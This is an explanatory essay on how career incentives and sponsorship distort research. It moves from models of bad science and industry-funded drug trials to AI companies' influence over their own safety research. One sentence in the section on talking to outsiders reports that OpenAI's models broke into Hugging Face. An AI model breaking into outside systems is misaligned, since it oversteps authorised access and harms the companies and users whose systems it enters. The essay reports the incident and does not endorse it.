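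Careful laboratories make fewer false discoveries but start fewer studies. The laboratories begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. The table shows the formulas' results for a laboratory with these values and for one that makes the least possible effort.

| Over 1,000 periods | Effort of 75 | Effort of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started | 625 | 1,000 |
| True effects found | 50 | 80 |
| False effects reported | 28 | 600 |
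| Share of positive findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

Journals in the simulation publish every new positive finding and no new negative ones, so the careless laboratory publishes nearly nine times as much as the careful one. In each period, one of the older laboratories closes, and one with a strong publishing record founds a new laboratory with nearly the same habits. Over a million periods, the laboratories' effort collapses.

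Smaldino and McElreath then let the laboratories in their model replicate each other's studies, and a failed replication took away 100 times as much credit as the original laboratory had gained from its finding. Effort still collapsed. Replicating half of all studies only slowed the decline, because some careless laboratories always escaped detection and ended up with the most credit.

They also looked for signs of this decline in real research. In 44 reviews of published studies in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011, the average chance of detecting a small effect was 24 per cent and had not improved. This fits the model, but also a simpler explanation, that large studies are expensive and most researchers misunderstand statistics.

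The model contained a programming error that stopped laboratories from using their own rate of repetition. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kohrt rebuilt the simulation from its written description and got a different result for repeated studies. In the corrected version, repeated studies briefly replaced almost all new work, because journals accepted every repetition. But laboratories repeated studies less and less carefully, and eventually careless new work brought greater rewards again. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction, and their main conclusion stood.

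Other assumptions give more hopeful results. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) let laboratories spend effort on theory to choose hypotheses that were more likely to be true. They found that this option could favour better research. A talk at a 2022 philosophy of science conference, *What do we learn from formal models of bad science*, objected that models of bad science build their conclusions into their assumptions. The objection has some force, since a simulation that rewards papers whether or not they are true will obviously reward careless ones. Smaldino and McElreath's less obvious finding is that harshly punishing the few who get caught may not be enough to prevent careless work.

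### Are irreproducible results inevitable?

*Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable* (Heesen, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion about scientists who do respond to incentives. Heesen argues that the rewards of science push them to put speed and impact ahead of reproducible results, and that the usual proposed reforms would only partly solve the problem.

A made-up example shows how competition for credit could lower quality. Suppose a scientist can write ten papers a year, of which seven are sound, or write six papers a year with more care, of which 5.7 are sound on average. Suppose also that a sound paper is worth one unit to society and an unsound one does one unit of harm.

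| What counts | Ten fast papers | Six careful papers |
|---|---|---|
| Every paper earns credit | 10 | 6 |
| Only sound papers earn credit | 7 | 5.7 |
| Value to society | 4 | 5.4 |

The careful papers are better for society, but the scientist earns more credit by working fast, even if her colleagues discover every unsound paper and take back the credit for it. She would choose to be careful only if she also lost, for each unsound paper, at least about half the credit that a sound one earns.

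"Inevitable" in Heesen's title is a strong word for this problem. He identifies conditions that are sufficient for it to arise and argues that they plausibly hold in much of science. His argument doesn't apply to fields where they don't hold, and it doesn't show how much unreliable work the problem produces.

### Does pressure to publish predict misconduct?

If pressure to publish corrupts scientists, those under the most pressure should behave worst. Daniele Fanelli has tested this in several ways, with mixed results. In *Do Pressures to Publish Increase Scientists' Bias?* (2010), he examined 1,316 papers by authors in the United States. Papers from states where academics published more per head were more likely to report that the evidence supported their hypothesis. That could be due to bias, but academics in those states may have been better at picking hypotheses.

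In *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage, Not Gender or Pressures to Publish, Affect Scientific Integrity* (2015), Fanelli, Costas and Larivière compared retracted and corrected papers with papers that were neither. They report that productive and highly cited researchers were less likely than others to have a paper retracted and more likely to correct one. The same was true of researchers in countries with a reputation for high pressure to publish. But retractions were more common in countries that pay scientists cash for individual publications.

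These findings count against the popular idea that ordinary career pressure drives scientists to fraud. They are weaker evidence against Smaldino and McElreath's model, in which honest but careless laboratories publish false findings that nobody would retract. Retractions also depend on somebody noticing a problem. Prominent scientists may be better at avoiding suspicion, although their work also has more readers who could notice problems.

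### Can scientists blame the incentives?

In his 2018 essay *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni criticises scientists who blame "the incentives" for their own bad practices. He argues that scientists rarely know whether cutting corners would help their careers. A student who leaves failed experiments out of a paper may think her future depends on it, when it might only raise her chance of a good university post from 7 per cent to 11. He adds that most students will leave academia either way, so they might as well do honest research. He also warns that a scientist who puts off being scrupulous until the next promotion will find the pressure just as strong then.

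Hill and Stein's survey supports part of this, since it found that structural biologists greatly overestimate what they lose by coming second. Yarkoni is also right that an incentive explains a bad decision without excusing it.

But even an advantage too small to excuse cutting corners can change a field. Suppose half the students in a field cut corners, and that they have an 11 per cent chance of a post while the others have 7 per cent, as in Yarkoni's figures. The corner-cutters will get about 61 per cent of the posts. If professors pass their habits on to their students, about 80 per cent of professors will cut corners after three generations. Appeals to conscience could slow this down, but people who listened to them would still be less likely to get jobs.

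### Where credit-seeking does harm

Competition for credit lowers quality when scientists gain a lot by being fast. Early structural biologists had a way to avoid this. If someone announced that they had grown crystals of a protein, others usually let that person work out the structure without competition. Scientists could still race to grow the crystals, but the winner could then take her time. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

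Scientists rushed their work on protein structures even though anyone can look up a structure's quality scores. But the scores let other scientists identify which structures need replacing and let drug designers avoid the bad ones. When readers can't tell careful work from careless work, as in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, they give both the same credit and build on both.

Somebody also has to gain by checking other people's results. Structural biologists often had good reason to solve an important protein's structure again, because other people wanted to use it. By contrast, Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that researchers repeat less than 1 per cent of studies in psychology. The philosopher Felipe Romero argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that the priority rule systematically discourages replication. An error in Smaldino and McElreath's own code went uncorrected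 for almost seven years, although the code was public and many people cited the paper. Kohrt, who found the error, had written his version of the code for a bachelor's thesis, for which a student can earn a degree by doing checks that would bring a professor little credit.

A commercial motive can reward accuracy better than academic credit does. Clancy describes Michaël Bikard's study of 39 discoveries that university and company scientists made independently. Patents were 23 per cent less likely to cite the university paper than the company paper on the same discovery. A biotechnology scientist told Bikard that he trusted companies more because an error would eventually make their drug fail. The difference in citations may also arise because inventors know more people in industry. The argument applies only to companies that, like Guinness, would lose money by getting the answer wrong.

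AI safety researchers may be most tempted to rush the findings that matter most, such as whether a new model can help someone build a weapon, because many teams will want to report them first. This temptation depends on researchers agreeing about which questions are important, as structural biologists largely do about proteins. It also depends on how much credit goes to the second team to report a finding, which may be the only team to check the first team's result.

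## How does a sponsor's money change results?

Companies pay for much of the research on whether their own products work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that industry funds 70 per cent of clinical trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. This makes medicine a good place to look for sponsorship bias, the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more often than comparable independent studies do. Researchers have also tested many drugs repeatedly with different funders, so the results can be compared.

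### How often sponsored studies favour the sponsor

The best-known summary comes from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) gathered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other sponsors. The table gives risk ratios, which show how many times as common something was in the company-sponsored studies as in the others.

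| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

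If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, the first ratio implies that about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. If conclusions matched results in 90 out of 100 independent papers, they would match in only about 75 out of 100 sponsored ones. The figure for harms is based on four papers and is too uncertain to mean much.

Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. They found no difference on the other standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they lost track of many patients. They concluded that sponsored studies have an industry bias these checks can't explain.

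The checks can miss a sponsor's influence because they look at one published study at a time. Suppose two drugs are equally good, so each comes out ahead in half of all trials. If one drug's maker publishes every trial that favours its drug and half of the others, two-thirds of its published trials will favour its drug, even though every one of them could be flawless. Compared with the half expected if every trial were published, that is a risk ratio of 1.33, about what the reviewers found.

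But a ratio like this could also arise without bias. The 75 papers mostly counted wins across different products, and companies may put money into the products most likely to succeed. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covered 409 sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and in 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. The same problem affects these figures, since trials often become famous because a drug works.

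The bias looks smaller in later reviews, which compared trials of similar treatments. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) covered 2,725 trials and found no statistically significant difference overall between the effects reported in commercially funded trials and in others. It estimated that commercially funded trials exaggerated the treatment's effect by 5 per cent, with an interval from 15 per cent exaggeration to 6 per cent understatement. In the studies that looked at whether the funder could have influenced the trial directly, trials at high risk of such influence exaggerated effects by 12 per cent on average. The reviewers had planned this comparison in advance but said that it needed confirmation.

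In a larger project, *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, an overlapping team (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) has assembled 4,936 trials. In a preliminary analysis of about a fifth of them, commercial funding was associated with an estimated 10 per cent exaggeration of intervention effects.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

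Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and spent years paying for trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding.

Three trials are too few to settle the question, so Oostrom collected 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. All were randomised, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. She compared how each drug did against the same rival or placebo when its maker was involved in the trial and when it was not.

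In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that its maker sponsored, 47 per cent of patients on the drug responded to treatment, against 31 per cent on a placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25 and 23 per cent, a gap of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for paroxetine against placebo is the difference between these gaps, 14 points.

Across all the drugs, sponsorship added 0.17 standard deviations to a drug's measured advantage. That is about half the average advantage, which was 0.35 over the placebo, or over the least effective drug if there was no placebo. When Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials with each other, the sponsorship effect rose to 0.25. This increase makes sense if companies favour their own drugs and universities don't favour any.

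The sponsored trials also tended to be about four years earlier, and a drug may look unusually good at first because only drugs with good early results get approved. Adjusting for time since approval cut the effect to 0.14, so timing seems to explain some of the effect but not most of it.

Oostrom found little sign that companies had rigged the trials themselves. The trial features she could observe, such as dose, length and the patients' age, explained about 4 per cent of the sponsorship effect. This estimate is very imprecise, and she couldn't observe some things that might matter, such as how closely doctors monitored their patients.

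Selective publication mattered much more. Sponsored trials were more likely to appear in a journal if the sponsor's drug had done well, but this link was weak for other trials. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23 per cent had results in Oostrom's data. Selective publication explains between about 50 and 90 per cent of the sponsorship effect, depending on what one assumes about the missing trials. The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require advance registration.

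Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues that researchers should abandon the idea of funding bias, partly because nobody has identified a clear mechanism. But selective publication is a fairly clear mechanism. If a sponsor leaves unfavorable trials unpublished, doctors who can read only the published ones will overrate the drug. Part of the disagreement may be about the word "bias", since Roig-Loscertales starts from Cochrane's definition, and a sound trial isn't faulty just because it is unpublished.

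### What else a company can do

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a sponsor can influence results, including selective publication. Most of these involve no fraud. The paper focuses mainly on social media, where the companies also own most of the data that a critic would need.

A company can hide its internal research. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children using its apps and virtual-reality headsets. They said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some sensitive data. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Both accounts could be true, because a record of what happened to a child can be both private information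 and evidence of harm.

A sponsor can choose which results to publish. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no study in which Facebook reported that a measure against hate speech had failed. They suspect that the company had tried other measures, but acknowledge that outsiders cannot know.

A sponsor can also make choices in the design of a study that favour one answer. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a result at least that large would have less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring if there were no real effect. Someone who tests for twenty effects that don't exist can expect one result to be statistically significant by chance, so careful researchers apply a stricter standard when they test many things at once.

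Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's researchers used different statistical standards for different questions. A study of Facebook's benefits for well-being accepted p-values up to 0.1, and studies of whether Facebook increased voter turnout used the usual 0.05. But when Meta and outside academics studied possible harm to the 2020 US election, they corrected for multiple tests. They found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent, with a p-value of 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it.

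| Standard | Used for | Would the Trump result count as significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Benefits to well-being | Yes |
| Below 0.05 | Benefits to voter turnout | Yes |
| Below 0.05 after correction | Possible harm to the election | No |

The comparison is striking, but it doesn't prove that anyone chose the standards to suit Meta. Different teams published the well-being study in 2010 and the Trump result in 2024, and scientific habits changed a good deal in between. The correction was also good practice, so the lenient standard for benefits needs defending. Someone who read only the election study would have had no reason to object to it.

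The researchers on the election project pointed out that they had registered their plans in advance and so couldn't have hidden any results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues replied that Meta took 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the time of the study, which became known only later. They compared this to fitting a factory with air filters only while someone measures its pollution.

Outside researchers can be useful to a company because they look more independent than its staff, and it can choose which ones to fund. Reviews of the evidence by researchers with soda industry money, for example, are much more likely than others to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. A company can also pay for research that distracts from its product. Tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos, which also causes lung cancer.

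Finally, a company can withhold data from outsiders. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete the data they had already collected or pay $42,000 a month. Even a company that agrees to share data may provide it late or incomplete. Academics who joined a data-sharing programme with Meta waited almost two years for the data. They published several papers before anyone discovered that it left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say there is no indication that this was deliberate, but Meta had little incentive to get it right.

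These examples are hand-picked, and the researchers who picked them have an interest too, since they call for more public money for independent research on technology, their own field. Some of them have since tried to measure the problem. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) covers 295 papers on social media in leading journals. In 49 per cent of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft.

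That definition is broad, since writing one paper with a Google employee is enough. Such ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. Companies steering attention towards users could explain this pattern, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that they can't show it. Researchers who study users may simply need the companies' data more. A tenth of the authors received 79 per cent of the support, measured in years of funding or collaboration.

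### How honest researchers can produce a biased average

Concentrated funding can bias a field even if it never changes anyone's mind. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, take their main example from heart medicine. In the late 1970s, many cardiologists thought that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown at Harvard warned that the drugs might make some patients worse, and his group judged them by whether patients died, which took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic, and they judged the drugs by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

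The drug companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth held the same views as before he took their money, but the money let him publish a great deal, and he went on to write textbooks and advise the government. His way of measuring success became standard, even among researchers without company money.

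In 1989 a large trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo in patients who had survived a heart attack. After ten months, 7.7 per cent of those on the drugs had died, compared with 3 per cent on the placebo. By one estimate, such drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner call this process industrial selection. A company shifts a field by supporting honest researchers whose methods already suit it.

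Suppose a drug makes people feel better for a week and then stops working. Ten researchers study it, and each publishes two studies a year. Five of them check on patients after a week, and correctly report that the drug helps 10 extra patients in 100. The other five check after a year, and correctly report that it helps nobody. The average published benefit is 5 in 100.

The maker now pays the five researchers who check after a week to do six more studies a year each. It doesn't ask them to change anything, and they don't. Together they now publish 40 studies a year while the others still publish 10, so the average benefit rises to 8.

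Eventually all ten retire and are replaced. If students learn their methods from whoever publishes most, about eight of the ten new researchers will check after a week. The company could then stop paying, and the average would stay at 8.

| | Studies a year that check after a week | Studies a year that check after a year | Average published benefit, per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company pays | 10 | 10 | 5 |
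| While it pays the first five | 40 | 10 | 8 |
| Next generation, if it keeps paying | 64 | 4 | 9.4 |
| Next generation, if it stops | 16 | 4 | 8 |

A reader could go through all these studies and interview the researchers without finding any wrongdoing. The remedy would be to ask what each study measured rather than average their results.

Holman and Bruner's own computer model simulates 20 researchers who want only the truth and share their data. Leaving patients untreated works 50 per cent of the time and the drug works 45 per cent of the time, but each researcher's method makes the drug look somewhat better or worse than it is. A company funds any researcher whose method makes the drug look more than 3 percentage points better than it is. The more money the company gives, the less likely the researchers are to settle on the right answer. If they all use the same method, the company cannot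 select among them, and its money has no such effect.

Public funding doesn't necessarily help. When a public agency in the simulation supports the most productive researchers, it mostly supports those the company has already made productive, so the field becomes less reliable. The agency does better if it ignores company-funded work when it decides who is productive. Real agencies might find that hard, since it means passing over people with excellent publication records.

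The simulation is pessimistic in that its researchers never ask which method is best. Real cardiologists did eventually run the trial that counted deaths, led in part by people who had taken industry money, but by then doctors had been prescribing the drugs for years.

### Good science that the public didn't hear about

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes, 2023) found that most of the forecasts by Exxon's scientists matched the warming that followed and were at least as skilful as those of academic and government scientists. Exxon's scientists also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and accurately predicted when human-caused warming would first be detectable.

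The company told the public something different. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's press release *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran said that ExxonMobil had exaggerated the uncertainties, criticised climate models and pretended not to know whether warming would ever be measurable. ExxonMobil maintains that its critics have accused it falsely.

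*New study puts a number on what 'Exxon knew' decades ago* (2023) reports that the company's forecasts, which date from 1977 to 2003, came from peer-reviewed papers as well as internal documents. Anyone with access to a good library could have read some of them. It is therefore too simple to call this a case of buried research, as people often do, or to say that the company chose not to disclose its findings, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues do. Still, far more people would have heard the company's public statements than read the papers.

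In the 1980s, a German laboratory owned by the tobacco company Philip Morris tested second-hand smoke on animals and found that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette was more toxic, gram for gram, than the smoke that smokers inhale. The company didn't publish this. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely than others to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

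Like Guinness, both companies presumably wanted accurate answers for their own use, but they had no such reason to want the public to be well informed. Exxon's public statements were less reliable than its scientists' research, so neither was a good guide to how far to trust the other. It therefore helps to ask whether a company's research, including an AI company's tests of its own models, was meant to inform its managers or to persuade somebody else.

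### The case for using sponsored research

Oostrom found that companies sponsor trials of more effective psychiatric drugs than governments and universities do, which defenders of industry funding can point to. She also found that companies choose weaker drugs for comparison. Both choices make sponsored trials look good, but neither affects her main estimate, because it compares trials of the same pair of drugs.

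Defenders can also say that sponsored trials are often well run, and the Cochrane figures on blinding support this. A company that hopes to satisfy a regulator has good reason to follow the rules carefully, and it can afford to. This is a reason to believe the results a sponsored trial reports for its own patients, but it doesn't show how many other trials the company ran.

Rosenbaum (2015), in *Reconnecting the Dots*, an essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued that doctors let emotion distort their judgment of ties between doctors and industry. She accepted that some of these ties compromise science, but thought that others had brought great benefits. As she put it in *CMAJ*, a Canadian medical journal, "nobody wins" when doctors refuse to use robust data from a company-sponsored trial.

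Many readers were furious. One reply, *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* (2015), dismissed Rosenbaum's worries about silenced debate as "fear mongering about straw men". It pointed out that drug and device companies had made 4.45 million payments, worth nearly $3.7 billion, to American doctors and teaching hospitals in the last five months of 2013. Those figures make it hard to believe that shame has driven doctors away from industry. They don't refute her point about data, because a robust trial is still robust however much its sponsor has spent on doctors.

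The evidence suggests discounting sponsored trials but not discarding them. Oostrom's figures imply that sponsorship accounts for about half of a sponsored drug's average advantage over the other treatments in its trial. Her rough estimate is that if regulators adjusted for this, they would approve about 10 per cent fewer psychiatric drugs, and doctors would write 8 to 18 per cent fewer prescriptions for such drugs.

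Trusting every sponsored trial less by the same average amount will be too harsh on some trials and too lenient on others, so it helps to know whether the company could have hidden an unwelcome result. If doctors ignored sponsored research altogether, they would have very little evidence about new drugs, because a drug's maker has usually run most of the trials by the time doctors can prescribe it.

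## Does working for an AI company distort safety research?

An AI company can push its safety research towards reassuring conclusions without asking anyone to falsify a result. It pays its researchers partly in shares, decides what they may publish and whom they may talk to, owns the models and computers they need, and chooses which projects to staff. Former employees, journalists and outside evaluators have documented all of these forms of influence since 2024, mostly at OpenAI and Anthropic. That doesn't show that these two companies are worse than their rivals, because resignations from famous companies get a lot of attention and a company that gives outsiders access also gives them more to criticise.

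### Shares and silence

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and the agreement barred anyone who signed from revealing that it existed. OpenAI had used such terms since at least 2019. Outsiders learned of them because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left the company, refused to sign and told Piper about them.

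OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, that it embarrassed him, and that the company had never taken any shares back. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise, unless the company had made them the same promise.

The threat could work even if OpenAI never intended to carry it out, because few people would risk most of their savings to find out. It applied only to criticism, so outsiders who heard former employees only praise OpenAI's safety work couldn't tell whether those employees were satisfied or had agreed not to criticize the company.

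OpenAI has dropped those terms, but an employee with valuable shares, there or at Anthropic, still has a reason to keep quiet.

### Approval before publication

Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI, then advised its leaders on how ready the company and the world were for human-level AI. He left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that the company reviewed its publications from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules, but he felt they had become too strict for him.

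Brundage also wanted to be less biased. He had tried to be impartial about OpenAI but was sure he hadn't entirely succeeded, because it is difficult to judge an organisation whose staff you work with every day. He was about to start or join a non-profit, where a reputation for independence would help him, so he had some reason to stress this motive. But few people admit that their own past work was probably biased, and he still advised most people who could work at OpenAI to do so.

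OpenAI's economists had been part of Brundage's team. When he left, they moved to a new group under the company's first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. One of them, Tom Cunningham, resigned in September 2025. He wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a *WIRED* investigation. At least one other economist also left. Anonymous sources told *WIRED* that the company had become reluctant to publish work on harms such as job losses and preferred favourable findings, such as one that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

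OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said that it had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that he did not want OpenAI to avoid hard subjects. But he added that OpenAI both did research and released the technology its economists studied, so people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes.

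Neither eWeek's summary nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* identifies a study that OpenAI blocked, and most of the accusers are anonymous. The company's replies don't settle much either, because a team can do more research while its managers publish a smaller share of it. Kwon's message could be a reason to publish bad news with proposed solutions or a reason to withhold it.

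According to Gizmodo, Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who made his name handling political crises for Bill Clinton. This may be the most telling detail about the team, because someone responsible for a company's relations with governments has a strong interest in how its research on unemployment turns out, whether or not he ever interferes.

### Talking to outsiders

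Confidentiality rules protect users' private data and trade secrets, but they can also stop researchers from asking outsiders to check their work. In October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

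The researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. In an open letter quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they warned that former colleagues were now afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. OpenAI replied that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust", that it had investigated before firing them, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

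Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing them, its remaining safety researchers may now hesitate to show a worrying result to anyone outside the company. OpenAI could reduce that fear by stating clearly what researchers may share and with whom.

### Models, computers and time

Safety researchers also depend on their employer for computing power. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of the OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety staff had left within a few months. Its sources said that staff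 had only nine days to test the safety of the model GPT-4o before its launch.

Short deadlines can make a model look safer without anyone intending it. A team with nine days to test a model will find fewer flaws than a team with ninety, and could truthfully report that it found few.

Outsiders need even more help from the company, because only it has the training data, the internal incident reports and the records of how people use its models. The non-profit evaluator METR has obtained unusually good access to some of this material at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's largest project there, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen interviews with employees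 and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. But readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

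That is a plausible reason, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to rivals. METR could also publish its main conclusions and reveal that Anthropic had made redactions. So readers have to trust METR's account of the hidden evidence rather than Anthropic's.

Other reviews gave the company more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the METR reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But an unused veto can still influence what reviewers write, and evaluators who hope to be given access again have a reason to be tactful.

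### Which harms companies study

A company can shape research without censorship by choosing which questions it hires people to study. Varma (2026) argues in *Corporate Influence as the Modern 'Thought Police' of AI Research* that companies now steer the whole field this way. On this view, companies rarely punish researchers for unwelcome interests, but reward them for convenient ones with salaries, promotion and prestige. Drug companies shifted heart medicine in much the same way by funding honest researchers whose methods already suited the companies.

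In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what companies study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or one of six leading American universities. They found most of the papers by searching titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, a public research database, for terms such as "language model", and added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

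To find the safety papers, the researchers first searched for words such as "risk", "bias" and "alignment", which kept about half of the papers. They then used an OpenAI language model to filter out those that weren't really about safety or reliability, which left 1,178. They also used a language model to sort these into eight categories. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided credit for it in proportion to each institution's number of authors.

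The companies' safety research was mostly about testing models and making them behave as intended, usually before release. University researchers did far more of the influential work on ethics and bias, such as whether a model treats job applicants differently by race. But the companies were not neglecting safety overall, since it made up 16 per cent of their generative AI papers, compared with 12 per cent of the universities'.

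Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for eight subjects they considered high-stakes once a model is in use. Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers mentioned any of them. The table converts their counts into papers per 1,000.

| Subject | University papers, per 1,000 | Company papers, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 15 | 5 |
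| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Factual and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

The companies devoted twice as large a share of their research as the universities did to factual and coding errors, which annoy paying customers. They devoted a much smaller share to misinformation, which mostly harms people who aren't customers. We would expect this if companies choose subjects partly by what improves their products. But some of these figures are based on very few papers, such as the companies' figure for misinformation, which comes from the equivalent of eight.

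The 4 per cent figure is also probably too low. Strauss and colleagues searched for medical papers using words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so they would have missed a paper that mentioned only patients and diagnoses. They also left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model and its safety tests. Companies often report tests of persuasion and misuse there instead of in separate papers.

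Universities neglected these subjects almost as much as companies did, so commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. University researchers may lack the data, since companies keep the records of how people use their models. Strauss and colleagues also blame a school of thought focused more on future catastrophes than on present harms, which reflects conviction more than money. They also have a cause of their own, since they run a project that campaigns for AI companies to disclose more, and their main recommendation is that companies share data with outside researchers.

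Even if the figures were exact, they would only show what companies don't study. A company that publishes nothing about addiction to chatbots may still do excellent research on whether its models lie to their testers. But its lack of publications on addiction isn't evidence that chatbots aren't addictive.

### Are company-funded papers better, or just better known?

Companies also fund research outside their own organisations. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked for funders in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share of papers with company funding rose from 0.6 per cent in 1998 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. These figures are probably too low, because some authors forget to name their funders or choose not to.

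Other researchers cited the company-funded papers much more often. The median company-funded paper received 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding.

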